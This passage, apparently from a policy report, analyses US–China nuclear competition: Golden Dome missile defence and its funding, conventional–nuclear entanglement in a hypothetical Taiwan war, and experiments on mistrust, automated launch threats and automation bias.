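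China's build-up strengthened the case for the missile, but the programme already existed. The first Trump administration proposed it in 2018, mainly as an answer to Russia. The Biden administration tried to cancel it in 2022, but Congress kept funding it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of this year's defence policy bill would go further by authorising new air-launched and ground-launched tactical weapons.

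Kadlec reasons that China might use a small nuclear weapon if it thought the United States had no proportionate reply. A Chinese strategist could see the same missile as a tool for limited American first use, since US policy does not rule out using nuclear weapons first. In August, Colby and Correll gave little indication whether they wanted the new options for starting a nuclear exchange or responding to one.

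### AI at Strategic Command

General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command before Correll, publicly argued for using AI. In October 2024 he said that AI provides "decision advantage" and would allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", but stressed that a human must take the decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. In March 2025 he told senators that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", but that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

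Chinese military researchers worry about this kind of language. A general who talks of faster decisions may mean that a president under attack would have longer to think, but the PLA researchers who wrote about a 90-second American decision imagined something closer to a faster strike. Talk of integrating conventional and nuclear capabilities can sound equally threatening to people who fear that American conventional weapons could destroy China's nuclear ones. Cotton's promise of human control addresses the fear that machines will launch missiles, but not the fear of a faster strike or of a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces.

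Much less is public about what the command has installed. Kadlec's April 2026 list of NC3 programmes consists of communication satellites and aircraft that would relay orders if ground links failed, and does not mention AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, found no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems or into formal nuclear decision-making. Participants in the FAS workshop thought the systems already used some AI, in early warning and signals processing. They may have been counting older software that Shanahan would not count as AI.

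Shanahan expects AI to influence nuclear decisions mostly indirectly. The Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other networks feed them. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise Chinese troop movements, and that summary might shape the advice a president receives without anyone at Strategic Command knowing that AI had been used. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any such use.

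*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into their command systems. The American statements support part of this, since officers plainly want the technology. But the statements don't include the number of systems in service, so nobody can use them to measure how fast the United States is moving or whether Chinese work has sped it up.

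### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence meant to stop attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The order covers ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles, and includes work on ways to defeat an enemy's missiles before launch.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, described a narrower aim for the programme on 17 September 2026, giving priority to defence against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". Decapitation means a surprise strike on the leaders who would order retaliation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon plans to finish a first stage by 2028, mostly by connecting existing sensors and interceptors, and a second stage by 2035 with newer technology such as lasers.

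The most disputed part is the space-based interceptor, a small rocket that would wait in orbit and strike a missile soon after launch, while its engines are still burning. Striking that early would avoid having to pick out the warhead among decoys, because the missile has not yet released them. But interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so the United States would have to buy a great many to keep a few over China at any given moment.

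The Space Force is running a prize competition to develop the interceptors, with four milestones. In August, Guetlein announced that 12 companies had passed the first, a set of ground tests. For the second, companies must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space, with flights starting in 2027. Each successful team will receive $126 million, and the first to succeed will get another $40 million. The prizes should total about $3.2 billion. Contracts for a full constellation would come only if the programme's managers judged it feasible.

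Estimates of the total cost differ more than sixfold because they describe different systems. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) calculated in May 2026 that a defence able to do everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or $60 billion a year. Guetlein puts the programme at $185 billion over ten years, or $18.5 billion a year, and says outside analysts do not understand its design. The Pentagon refused the CBO's request for briefings on that design. If Guetlein's figure is right, the United States is probably buying much less than the order describes.

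### Why a leaky defence worries Beijing

A defence that could stop only a small part of a full Chinese attack might stop most of a Chinese retaliation. Suppose China has 300 warheads that can reach the United States, and American defences can destroy 40 before they run out of interceptors. If China fired everything, the defence would stop 40 warheads, or about 13 per cent, and 260 would arrive. If the United States attacked first and destroyed 85 per cent of the Chinese force, 45 warheads would be left. The same defence would stop 40 of them, or about 89 per cent, and five would arrive.

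China could restore the 45 arriving warheads by building more or by ensuring that more of its existing ones survive, and either would look threatening to Washington. If an attack would destroy 85 per cent of any force on the ground, China would need about 567 warheads beforehand for 85 to survive and 45 to get through. It would therefore have to build almost seven new warheads for each one the defence can stop. It could instead keep its 300 warheads and nearly double the share that survives, from 15 to 28 per cent, by hiding them better or launching sooner.

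The example assumes that the interceptors work, and Chinese decoys might defeat them. But a planner in Beijing deciding how many missiles to build now has to prepare for the defences of 2035, and cannot count on the decoys to work against them.

### Whether it would make war more likely

Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that there is no prospect of an effective defence against long-range missiles for the foreseeable future, but that the system would still do harm. They expect rivals to respond to the programme's ambition and budget, judging it by what it might become. These rivals would add warheads to their missiles, build weapons that fly around the defence, and prepare to attack its satellites and computers. According to ETV Bharat's *Pentagon Says China Recently Tested Space Weapon* (2026), the Pentagon confirmed on 1 December that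 China had tested a weapon in orbit.

Their main historical evidence is the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, announced in 2001. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian weapons as a direct response to it. That shows how Russia wanted to explain the weapons, but a government announcing an arms programme has reason to blame its rival. The evidence supports the general pattern better than it supports the case of China, which was much slower to expand its arsenal after the withdrawal.

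Lamb and Grego also think that interceptors in space would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so software would have to detect the launch and choose an interceptor with little time for anyone to check. Human control over American nuclear launches would not prevent an error by this software. If the system mistook a space launch or a test for an attack and shot it down, the country that launched it might conclude that a war had started.

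Guetlein's description of the programme contains its defenders' best answer. A modest defence might stop a few missiles from North Korea or from a submarine close to Washington. Protecting leaders could also calm a crisis, since a president who expected to survive the first minutes would have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. Jervis's argument about interceptors around silos uses similar reasoning. The commission also argues for stopping coercive attacks because China might otherwise fire two or three missiles and bet that the United States would back down.

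That argument works for a short-range defence around Washington, which would protect leaders without shielding the other cities that China might hit in retaliation. Interceptors in orbit could not be limited to protecting one city. Correll has also said that Strategic Command is choosing places to defend against attacks by "nuclear-armed adversaries", a term that covers China as well as North Korea.

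Some people in Washington share Lamb and Grego's worry that America's own defence purchases could feed the arms race. Democrats raised it at a House hearing in March 2026, according to New Kerala's *US faces challenge of deterring two nuclear peers* (2026). i24NEWS's *أميركا أمام تحدٍ نووي غير مسبوق* cites a November Wall Street Journal report of growing concern in Washington that wider American defences would speed up China's programme.

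### The fight over money

Congress gave missile defence $24 billion in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. It used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. For fiscal year 2027 the administration again asked for most of the money this way, with $17.12 billion through reconciliation and only $400 million in the regular budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

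The plan to rely on reconciliation to fund Golden Dome ran into trouble. In August the head of the programme warned that it would probably end without the extra money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that a second reconciliation bill was unlikely. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $9.4 billion through the regular budget, far more than the regular request but about $8.1 billion less than the total request. The committee's Republican majority thought that depending on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

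The White House has asked Congress for another $5 billion for Golden Dome in the stopgap funding bill, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*. Meanwhile, the programme is spending money from 2025. Its deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that work was moving ahead, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

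A Chinese planner would have little reason to find the Senate's cut to Golden Dome funds reassuring. The appropriators said they wanted steadier funding, and their bill also contains $32 billion for defensive interceptors of various kinds. The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* welcomes the cut partly because the think tank considers the system destabilising, but that was not the appropriators' stated reason.

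### Which responses are about China

American officials seldom give China as the only reason for a nuclear programme.

| Programme | Status in early December 2026 | Reasons officials give |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strategy review | Previewed in August, unpublished | China and Russia together |
| Extra warheads on missiles | Air Force ready, no order announced | End of New START; advocates cite China and Russia |
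| SLCM-N | In development, due in the early 2030s | Chinese and Russian regional weapons |
| Sentinel missile and Columbia submarine | In development, Sentinel late and over budget | Old equipment, then two nuclear peers |
| NC3 replacement | Under way | Old equipment and several nuclear adversaries |
| Golden Dome | First stage due by 2028, funding in dispute | All missile threats in 2025; decapitation and "rogue" attacks in 2026 |

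Most US spending on nuclear forces is due to their age. The CBO estimated in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, including the cost of operating current systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States put off replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers for decades and now has to replace them all at the same time. Senator Angus King called the resulting bill "the pig in the budgetary python" in April, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon’s High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul*.

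The Air Force chose a contractor for Sentinel, the successor to its Minuteman missile, in 2020, the year before outside analysts found China's silo fields. The United States would be buying a new missile even if China had stopped at 20 silos, though the growth of China's arsenal may affect how many warheads Sentinel carries. Sentinel's estimated cost has risen since 2020 from $78 billion to more than $141 billion, and the Air Force may have to keep some Minutemen until 2050.

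Officials who testify to Congress are usually asking for money, and a growing Chinese arsenal is a persuasive reason to grant it. Kadlec may believe his whole statement and still have chosen the reasons most likely to win votes. In November 2025 Correll said that existing forces were sufficient to deter China, Russia and North Korea, according to The Washington Times (2025), while also asking for complete modernisation and additional regional weapons. These positions are compatible, since weapons take a decade to build. But it is unclear from the testimony which additions the Pentagon would drop if China stopped its build-up.

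The timing of a test is no better as a guide to intent. On 17 November 2026 the Air Force test-launched a Minuteman missile, shortly before Trump met Xi Jinping and Putin to discuss nuclear limits, among other things. Global Strike Command said it had scheduled the test years earlier (Cook 2026, *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*). That is very likely true, because the United States conducts several such tests a year. But American analysts doubted China when it called its July submarine launch routine, and a Chinese analyst could be just as suspicious of the Minuteman test.

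Better evidence of a US response to China would be a military requirement that changed after 2021 in a way that Russia, North Korea and old equipment could not explain. The most likely candidate is the number of warheads that American planners assign to Chinese silos, but the government keeps that number secret.

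## Conventional and space weapons on both sides

American planners calculate how many warheads they would need to destroy China's silos in a nuclear war. Chinese planners also fear American non-nuclear weapons, because a conventional missile can destroy a launcher or a radar, and a jammer can block a satellite's signals. Americans have begun to worry about similar Chinese weapons. In a war over Taiwan, both militaries would have strong reasons to use these weapons in the first days, even if neither government wanted to use nuclear weapons.

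### How a conventional attack can look like a nuclear one

*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, a 2018 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Acton, Li and Zhao, describes several forms of entanglement: conventional weapons that can threaten nuclear forces, missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, warning and communication systems that serve both nuclear and conventional operations, and nuclear and conventional units that share a base. China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan conventional attacks on entangled targets, since destroying them would help win a conventional war.

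In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) describes three ways such attacks could lead to a nuclear war that nobody intended. The most familiar is crisis instability. If American missiles destroyed a Chinese warning radar, China might conclude that its nuclear forces were the next target. It might then move its nuclear missiles out of their garrisons to protect them, and American officers could mistake this for preparation to fire.

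The second danger, which Acton called "misinterpreted warning", is that the United States misjudges China's intentions. China might attack American infrared satellites to help its conventional missiles get past the defences of air bases in Japan. Those satellites would also detect a nuclear attack on American cities, so Washington might think China was about to launch one.

The third is the "damage-limitation window". Even if Washington expected no imminent nuclear attack, it might fear that without its satellites it could no longer find and destroy Chinese missiles if the war turned nuclear later, and so feel pressure to act while it still could. Acton later added a preface to correct readers who took this to mean that the United States could disarm China. He thinks it could not, but American forces plan for damage-limitation operations, and a president might not know how badly they would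 work. If the Pentagon's unpublished review does play down damage limitation, this pressure should ease.

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review could add to the danger because it threatened possible nuclear retaliation for conventional attacks on nuclear warning and command systems. The Trump administration said in March 2026 that the review was still valid, so the threat presumably stands. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, thought the threat disproportionate and easy to dismiss as bluster.

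In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), Caitlin Talmadge uses the term "conventional counterforce" for conventional attacks that destroy or endanger parts of a nuclear force, including the weapons themselves, the escorts that protect missile submarines, and the networks that carry orders. Talmadge argues that Chinese leaders under such an attack might reasonably fear for their deterrent and see a limited nuclear strike as their least bad response, despite China's no-first-use pledge.

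### Missiles with two roles

The DF-26 is the clearest example of an entangled weapon. It can reach Guam, where the United States has large air and naval bases, and may be accurate enough to hit a moving aircraft carrier. Crews can reportedly switch it quickly from a conventional to a nuclear warhead, which is known as "hot swapping". In a war, American commanders would want to destroy every DF-26 launcher they could find, but China could also use those launchers for nuclear missiles, as Talmadge (2021) told a congressional commission in *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship*.

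If one in ten DF-26 launchers in the field held a nuclear warhead and American forces could not tell which, destroying ten launchers would carry about a 65 per cent chance of hitting at least one nuclear weapon, and destroying 30 would carry about a 96 per cent chance. A commander could be careful about each strike and still be almost certain to destroy a Chinese nuclear weapon within days.

Both militaries want software that finds such targets faster. The Pentagon's Maven programme began in 2017 with software that spotted objects in drone video, and American commands now use its successor to identify targets in data from many kinds of sensor. PLA units have published tenders for comparable tools, which shows that they want them but not whether the PLA already has them.

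Recognition software would find DF-26 launchers faster, but it could not tell nuclear from conventional ones by appearance because the difference is inside the missile. It might learn indirect clues, such as which storage site a convoy had visited, since nuclear warheads probably have their own sites. Those clues would be as useful for hunting the nuclear missiles as for sparing them, and China could not know which purpose the software served.

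China also has a conventionally armed missile, the DF-27, that the Pentagon believes can reach parts of the United States. Its estimated range is 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, enough to reach Alaska. In 2019 Acton thought that only one American long-range warning radar, at Fylingdales in Britain, was likely to matter much for defence against conventional ballistic missiles. Longer-range conventional missiles would make the other radars useful for this too, giving an enemy a conventional military reason to attack them. A DF-27 aimed at Alaska would create this reason to attack radars that the United States built to warn of nuclear attack.

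The United States has moved conventional missiles closer to China. In 2024 its army took a launcher for Tomahawk cruise missiles to the northern Philippines. Tomahawks fired from there could reach parts of eastern China, but not the silo fields. *Keeping a U.S.-China Conflict over Taiwan Under the Nuclear Threshold* (Geist, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Air Force, describes a more alarming hypothetical deployment: a few expensive hypersonic missiles on Guam, designed to hit deeply buried bunkers. They would be easy to destroy there, so the United States would have an incentive to fire them early. Beijing might then conclude that their only purpose was to kill its leaders at the start of a war.

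### Sensors with two jobs

American forces fighting near Taiwan would be thousands of kilometres from home with few bases nearby, and would depend on satellites to find ships, guide missiles and pass messages. The infrared satellites that watch for intercontinental missiles also warn the defences around bases and ships of shorter-range ones. After the Cold War the United States cut costs by keeping fewer back-ups for its nuclear command system, so each satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces matters more.

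China has apparently thought about how to reach these satellites, the most important of which orbit about 36,000 kilometres up. Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) reports that China fired a rocket to around 30,000 kilometres. The researcher Wang Ting found no evidence for the claim that the launch was a scientific mission, and concluded that the most likely targets for such a weapon were American early-warning satellites over Asia. Fravel and colleagues found that China also relies on anti-satellite weapons to protect its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. An American officer who saw a warning satellite fail therefore could not safely assume that China had a purely conventional reason for attacking it.

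The same problem is developing on the Chinese side. Chinese warning radars generally cannot detect the conventional weapons that the United States had in 2019, but they can track many American satellites, so American commanders might want to destroy the radars to protect those satellites. China's warning satellites are its best means of detecting hypersonic glide weapons, which fly too low for long-range radars to detect well. Acton expected that if the United States deployed conventional glide weapons, Chinese satellites previously used only for nuclear warning would almost inevitably gain a role in conventional defence, giving American commanders a new reason to attack them. Such attacks would be especially dangerous if China planned to launch on warning, because losing its sensors could make its leaders fear that they had to fire their silo missiles or lose them.

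In cyber operations, code that only collects intelligence can look like code that will disable a system. In a war, China might find an American program inside a network that carries both conventional and nuclear orders, and it would have little time to work out what the program did.

### Weapons in orbit

Both countries' orbital weapons became more visible in 2026. In September the US military acknowledged that it had put weapons in space, after warning for years that China and Russia might do so. China tested one of its own in late October, and Reuters revealed the test on 1 December. According to ETV Bharat, the first account described a weapon that could attack another satellite.

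On 4 December Reuters reported a different target, a missile that China had launched from Earth. In The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, three people familiar with the test said that China had fired a projectile at the missile from a satellite called Shiyan-33. The satellite is about the size of a large car and had been in orbit since March, and Chinese state media had described its mission as scientific experiments on the space environment. Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit the missile. The test was the first publicly known attempt to shoot down a missile from orbit.

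Both accounts of the weapon may be right, because an interceptor that can hit a missile may also be able to hit a satellite. Threatening satellites takes far fewer interceptors than stopping missiles. If an interceptor can reach any missile launched within 500 kilometres of the point beneath it, it covers about one part in 650 of the Earth's surface. A country would then need about 650 evenly spread interceptors to keep an average of one in range of a given launch site, and about 6,500 to stop ten missiles launched together from one place. A satellite follows a predictable path, so an attacker can wait for it to come close. A dozen interceptors could therefore threaten satellites that an army needs, even though they would be almost useless as a missile shield.

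Shiyan-33 is in low orbit, far below the main American warning satellites, so its projectile probably could not reach them. But the United States is also placing many missile-tracking satellites in low orbit, so that losing a few matters less. An attack on several of them could be meant to hide conventional missiles from American defences, or to prepare for a nuclear attack.

Other governments also cannot tell what China wants the weapon for. It might be the start of a defence against American missiles, or a tool for attacking satellites in a conventional war. China might also use it against the American interceptors planned for Golden Dome, which would protect its ability to retaliate. In Jervis's terms, attacking the interceptors would be defensive and building a missile defence could be offensive, but the hardware would be much the same. Chinese planners face the same uncertainty about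 American interceptors.

Each government has treated the other's activity as a reason to continue. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a conference that China's boldness had surprised him, according to Fakti.bg's *China Tests Orbital Weapon to Intercept a Missile*. President Trump said that the United States also tests weapons in space, and that China's test vindicated his decision to create the Space Force. The Chinese embassy said that Beijing opposes the weaponisation of space. The test was probably not a response to the American Golden Dome programme, because Trump ordered that programme only 14 months before China launched Shiyan-33, and engineers had probably started work on Shiyan-33 by then.

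### A war over Taiwan that neither side wants to go nuclear

Suppose China blockades Taiwan, the United States sends forces to break the blockade, and both presidents have privately ruled out using nuclear weapons. The sequence below is invented, but it draws on dangers that Acton, Talmadge and the RAND study describe.

1. China moves DF-26 launchers out of their garrisons so that American missiles cannot catch them there. American analysts see nuclear-capable launchers dispersing and cannot exclude preparations for a nuclear strike.
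2. The United States flies B-52 bombers to the region to fire conventional missiles. Some B-52s can also carry nuclear weapons. Geist and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, massed bombers alone could persuade Beijing that an attack on its leaders was coming.
3. China jams and damages American warning satellites to help its conventional missiles reach air bases in Japan. Washington has to consider whether China is blinding it before a nuclear attack.
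4. American missiles destroy air defences and radars along the Chinese coast, including the large warning radar in Zhejiang province, which can track American satellites. To Beijing, this could look like the opening of a corridor for an attack on its nuclear forces. China also loses a check on false alarms, since a wrecked radar detects nothing whether or not missiles are coming.
5. American forces destroy a transmitter on the coast that sends orders to Chinese attack submarines, and sink several of those submarines because they threaten American ships. China's missile submarines use the same transmitters and rely on the attack submarines for protection. Beijing can no longer reach its nuclear weapons at sea and may think that this was the purpose.
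6. With the help of recognition software, American forces find and destroy 30 DF-26 launchers. Some held nuclear warheads. China cannot tell whether the Americans knew.
7. The United States decides to bomb a munitions factory near Beijing, and first destroys the air defences around the city. Chinese leaders see bombers approaching the capital through the gap. A PLA text from 2004 lists conventional strikes of medium or high intensity on the capital among four conditions for nuclear signalling.
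8. China fires a conventional DF-27 at an air base in Alaska. American officers see a long-range missile heading for the United States and cannot identify its warhead before it lands.

By the seventh step, Chinese leaders would have watched the United States damage their launchers, radars, submarines and air defences while their information got worse. Talmadge thinks they might tolerate any one of these losses but could interpret the pattern as an attempt to disarm them. They might then use a nuclear weapon against an air base, or explode one at sea as a warning. Talmadge says this is a deduction, and that Chinese experts often deny that China would bargain this way.

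The pattern of American acts could matter more than any single act. Suppose Chinese leaders start with a 5 per cent suspicion that the United States means to destroy their nuclear forces, and think each of the five acts in the list is 80 per cent likely if that is the plan and 50 per cent likely if it is not. One act raises their suspicion to about 8 per cent, and all five raise it to about 36 per cent.

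That calculation treats each act as separate evidence. If all five were parts of one standard air campaign, seeing them together would reveal no more than seeing the first, and the estimate should stay at 8 per cent. Chinese officers who understood American conventional planning well would therefore be less alarmed. Geist and colleagues want American planners to make the pattern less frightening by choosing different targets. Instead of the factory near Beijing, for instance, bombers could attack two of its suppliers elsewhere, though this would take more flights and put crews at more risk.

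Talmadge's main historical evidence is China's border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969. Chinese leaders first dismissed Soviet nuclear threats, then convinced themselves on three occasions that an attack was imminent. They even suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing carried nuclear weapons. China put its small nuclear force on alert, although according to Talmadge, Moscow never intended to strike. Leveringhaus (2017), reviewing Talmadge's article in *Article Review 85*, finds the example controversial because historians have not fully explored the archives, China was emerging from the worst of the Cultural Revolution, and its relations with Moscow in 1969 were far worse than its relations with Washington in 2017.

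### How likely escalation is

*Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, an article in *International Security*, reaches a very different conclusion from Talmadge's. It examines the pressure to use weapons before losing them, accidental or unauthorised launches, and American attempts to limit damage, and judges the risk that a major conventional war would inadvertently go nuclear "extremely low".

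Some of Talmadge's own findings support the optimists. In the 2017 article, she concluded that American conventional operations were unlikely to threaten China's intercontinental missiles directly, since most are far from Taiwan. At that time the question was whether China could hide a couple of dozen mobile missiles. By 2025 it had 124 mobile launchers, and Geist and colleagues assess that it now has a secure second-strike capability. With that many missiles inland, China has less reason to panic over losing some DF-26s. The build-up that alarms Washington may have made this kind of escalation less likely. Greater reliance on launch on warning would make it more likely, because China would then have more to fear from losing a radar.

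Entanglement might also prevent a war. If American leaders believe that attacking DF-26 launchers could start a nuclear exchange, they may hesitate to attack them, or to fight over Taiwan at all. Talmadge suspects that China may have designed the missile partly to have this effect. Acton and colleagues likewise think that China may not want to separate its nuclear and conventional forces, since that could make it harder to deter attacks on the conventional ones. The strategy amounts to what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". It is most useful before a war. Once American commanders decide that they must destroy the launchers to protect Guam, entanglement endangers China as well.

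*China's Missile Forces* (Logan, 2021) casts doubt on the idea that China chose entanglement as a strategy. It finds China's missile forces moderately entangled, with what appear to be separate lines of command for nuclear and conventional missiles. Chinese military writers praise dual-use missiles for saving resources and adding flexibility, and they say little about the risk of escalation. This suggests that the mixing grew out of the Rocket Force's own habits and budgets. How little they say about escalation is weak evidence, because a strategy of entanglement would be secret, but their repeated praise for efficiency offers an ordinary explanation. Some Chinese strategists may since have recognized both the risks and the deterrent effect, partly because Americans kept raising their concerns.

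Logan's finding makes the deterrence argument less reassuring. If Americans think China planned the mixing carefully, they may take more risks, assuming Beijing has prepared for accidents. If Beijing has not thought about them, it is more likely to panic when one happens.

Chinese and American experts also differ on how a war might escalate. According to *Dangerous Confidence?*, a study of Chinese views on escalation, Chinese strategists are confident that a conflict with the United States would not become nuclear, which may stop them from noticing the risks. Americans worry more about inadvertent escalation but are more confident that nuclear use could remain limited. After a first nuclear explosion, American officials might expect the exchange to stop there, while Chinese leaders would have just seen that they were wrong to plan on the war staying conventional.

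## Experiments on mistrust, automation and escalation

Chinese and American experts cannot settle their disagreement about escalation without a real war between their countries, so researchers have turned to experiments. They describe a fictional crisis to participants or have them play it as a game, change one detail for a randomly chosen part of the group, and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, a large difference probably comes from that detail. The main weakness is that participants don't face the real consequences of their decisions, such as the loss of a city.

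### Whether people see how threatening they look

The security dilemma is hard to escape partly because people who arm out of fear do not notice that they frighten others. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested for this in 2016 with matching survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics, published in 2024 as *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*. One scenario was set in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii, according to *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College. People in both countries thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. The pattern was stronger among Chinese respondents, who saw American intentions far more negatively than Americans saw Chinese ones.

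The researchers also tested a common remedy, asking some respondents to first consider the other side's perspective. Americans who did this became more willing to reciprocate a conciliatory step. Chinese respondents who did this became less willing to reciprocate and more inclined to escalate, because they took the American step as a sign of weakness. Abbe explains that the exercise strengthened their existing tendency to see American actions as signals of resolve rather than trust.

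If Chinese leaders reason the same way, an American concession on missile defence might not reassure them. But the survey is ten years old, and its respondents had no access to secret intelligence and no responsibility for the outcome. American opinion has also changed. The share of Americans who call China an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024, and Abbe suspects that Americans might now answer more like the Chinese respondents did in 2016.

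*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek 2025) reports newer surveys in both countries, from early 2020 and mid-2023. Respondents were prompted to think about one of four things that scholars expect to ease the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side frightens the other. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. The result for nuclear weapons is some evidence against the view that secure retaliation ends the dilemma. But a survey prompt is a weak treatment, and a government that knew its missiles would survive an attack might feel much safer than a citizen who had just read about deterrence.

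Thinking about the other side's view helps in some settings. In a simulated arms race between pairs of Canadians, described by Abbe, outcomes were more peaceful when both partners tried to understand each other's thinking. Sharing each other's feelings had the opposite effect. In a money-sharing game with students in China's Zhejiang province, those who considered their partner's perspective sent more money when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive. Considering the other side's perspective seems to amplify whatever relationship already exists, so it may be more useful to arms negotiators who share a task than to two publics who mostly hear about each other's weapons.

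One advantage of laboratory games with real payments is that mistrust costs the players money. Gries's *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict* describes a two-person game in which either player could strike first. The players were 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students. The Chinese and Japanese students struck each other and the Americans more often than they struck their compatriots. In a related experiment, 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews with experts. Those who saw a more positive account of US–China economic ties made fewer pre-emptive strikes against Chinese players. Most strikes were defensive, as Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar would suggest.

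That result seems to contradict Bell and Quek, who found that reminding people of economic ties had little effect. An expert on television may persuade people better than a survey question does, or people may strike less often without feeling any safer. The American sample was also small.

*The Damocles Delusion* finds that feeling powerful makes people see more threats, because they rely more on instinct to judge danger. It draws on experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and the language of American officials during the Cold War. The finding is a reason to doubt Kristensen and colleagues' hope that a larger arsenal would make Chinese leaders less anxious. The paper also raises the possibility that leaders of rising states feel more fear than leaders of declining ones. However, the experiments concern a general sense of power, and confidence that one's missiles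 would survive is more specific and might work differently.

### A computer that can launch

Automation could affect a crisis through the fear it causes in an opponent or the trust it inspires in its users. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) studies the opponent's fear, starting from the game of chicken, in which a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. A threat of nuclear war against a nuclear state is hard to make credible because carrying it out would be suicidal. That would not stop a computer unless it was programmed to take it into account, so an automated threat may be easier to believe.

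British respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat. Some read that Putin kept the final decision to launch, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

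In the first study, with 800 members of the public in 2023, the explicit threat raised the share who thought nuclear use likely from 35 to 56 per cent and reduced support for defying Putin from 54 to 45 per cent. Compared with people who read that Putin would decide, those who read about the AI system put the chance of nuclear use more than 12 percentage points higher and the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20 per cent against 11).

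A second study, with about 1,060 people, removed the sentence stressing that a computer would have the last word. The automated threat was still more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

The third study went to 117 members of the British Parliament, each of whom read all the versions.

| Type of threat | Average estimate of the chance of nuclear use | Opposition to defying Russia (7-point scale) |
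|---|---|---|
| No mention of nuclear weapons | 34.3% | 2.5 |
| Nuclear, Putin decides | 38.5% | 2.8 |
| Nuclear, AI system decides | 39.1% | 3.0 |

The MPs found the automated threat no more believable than the other nuclear threat, but about 9 percentage points fewer of them, or roughly ten people, would defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their own estimates when a machine was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to justify. The MPs also saw no significantly greater risk of an accident with the automated threat. In an earlier survey, a large majority of 85 international experts thought that technologies like AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

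Explicit threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. They made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, want a significant rise in defence spending, and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly strengthen these reactions, perhaps because they were already strong. A threat that works in one crisis may therefore give the other side a reason to arm before the next.

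Much of the experiment does not fit the US–China case. Neither government has threatened an automatic launch, and an automated system cannot frighten an adversary that does not know about it. The reasoning may apply better to launch on warning, which Schwartz and Horowitz list among the policies that tie a leader's hands. Beijing might want Americans to believe that it would launch its silo missiles quickly, whatever it intended to do in a real attack.

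### A computer that advises

The other danger is automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

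An officer with a week's training on a new warning system might therefore be a riskier user than either a complete novice or an engineer. The PLA admits that some of its officers find it hard to judge a situation for themselves, and they might be especially inclined to accept a machine's answer. But warning crews practise for years on the same displays and know that mistakes matter, while survey respondents lose nothing if they misidentify an object.

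Misplaced trust can cancel much of the benefit of better software. Suppose a warning system produces 100 false alarms over some period, and an officer who checks each one carefully lets 10 through to the leader. Engineers then improve the software so that it produces only 10 false alarms. If the officer now trusts it enough to accept half of them unchecked, and still catches nine-tenths of the rest, 5 reach the leader unchecked and, on average, another 0.5 despite a check. The number of false alarms that reach the leader has fallen only from 10 to 5.5, although the software produces a tenth as many.

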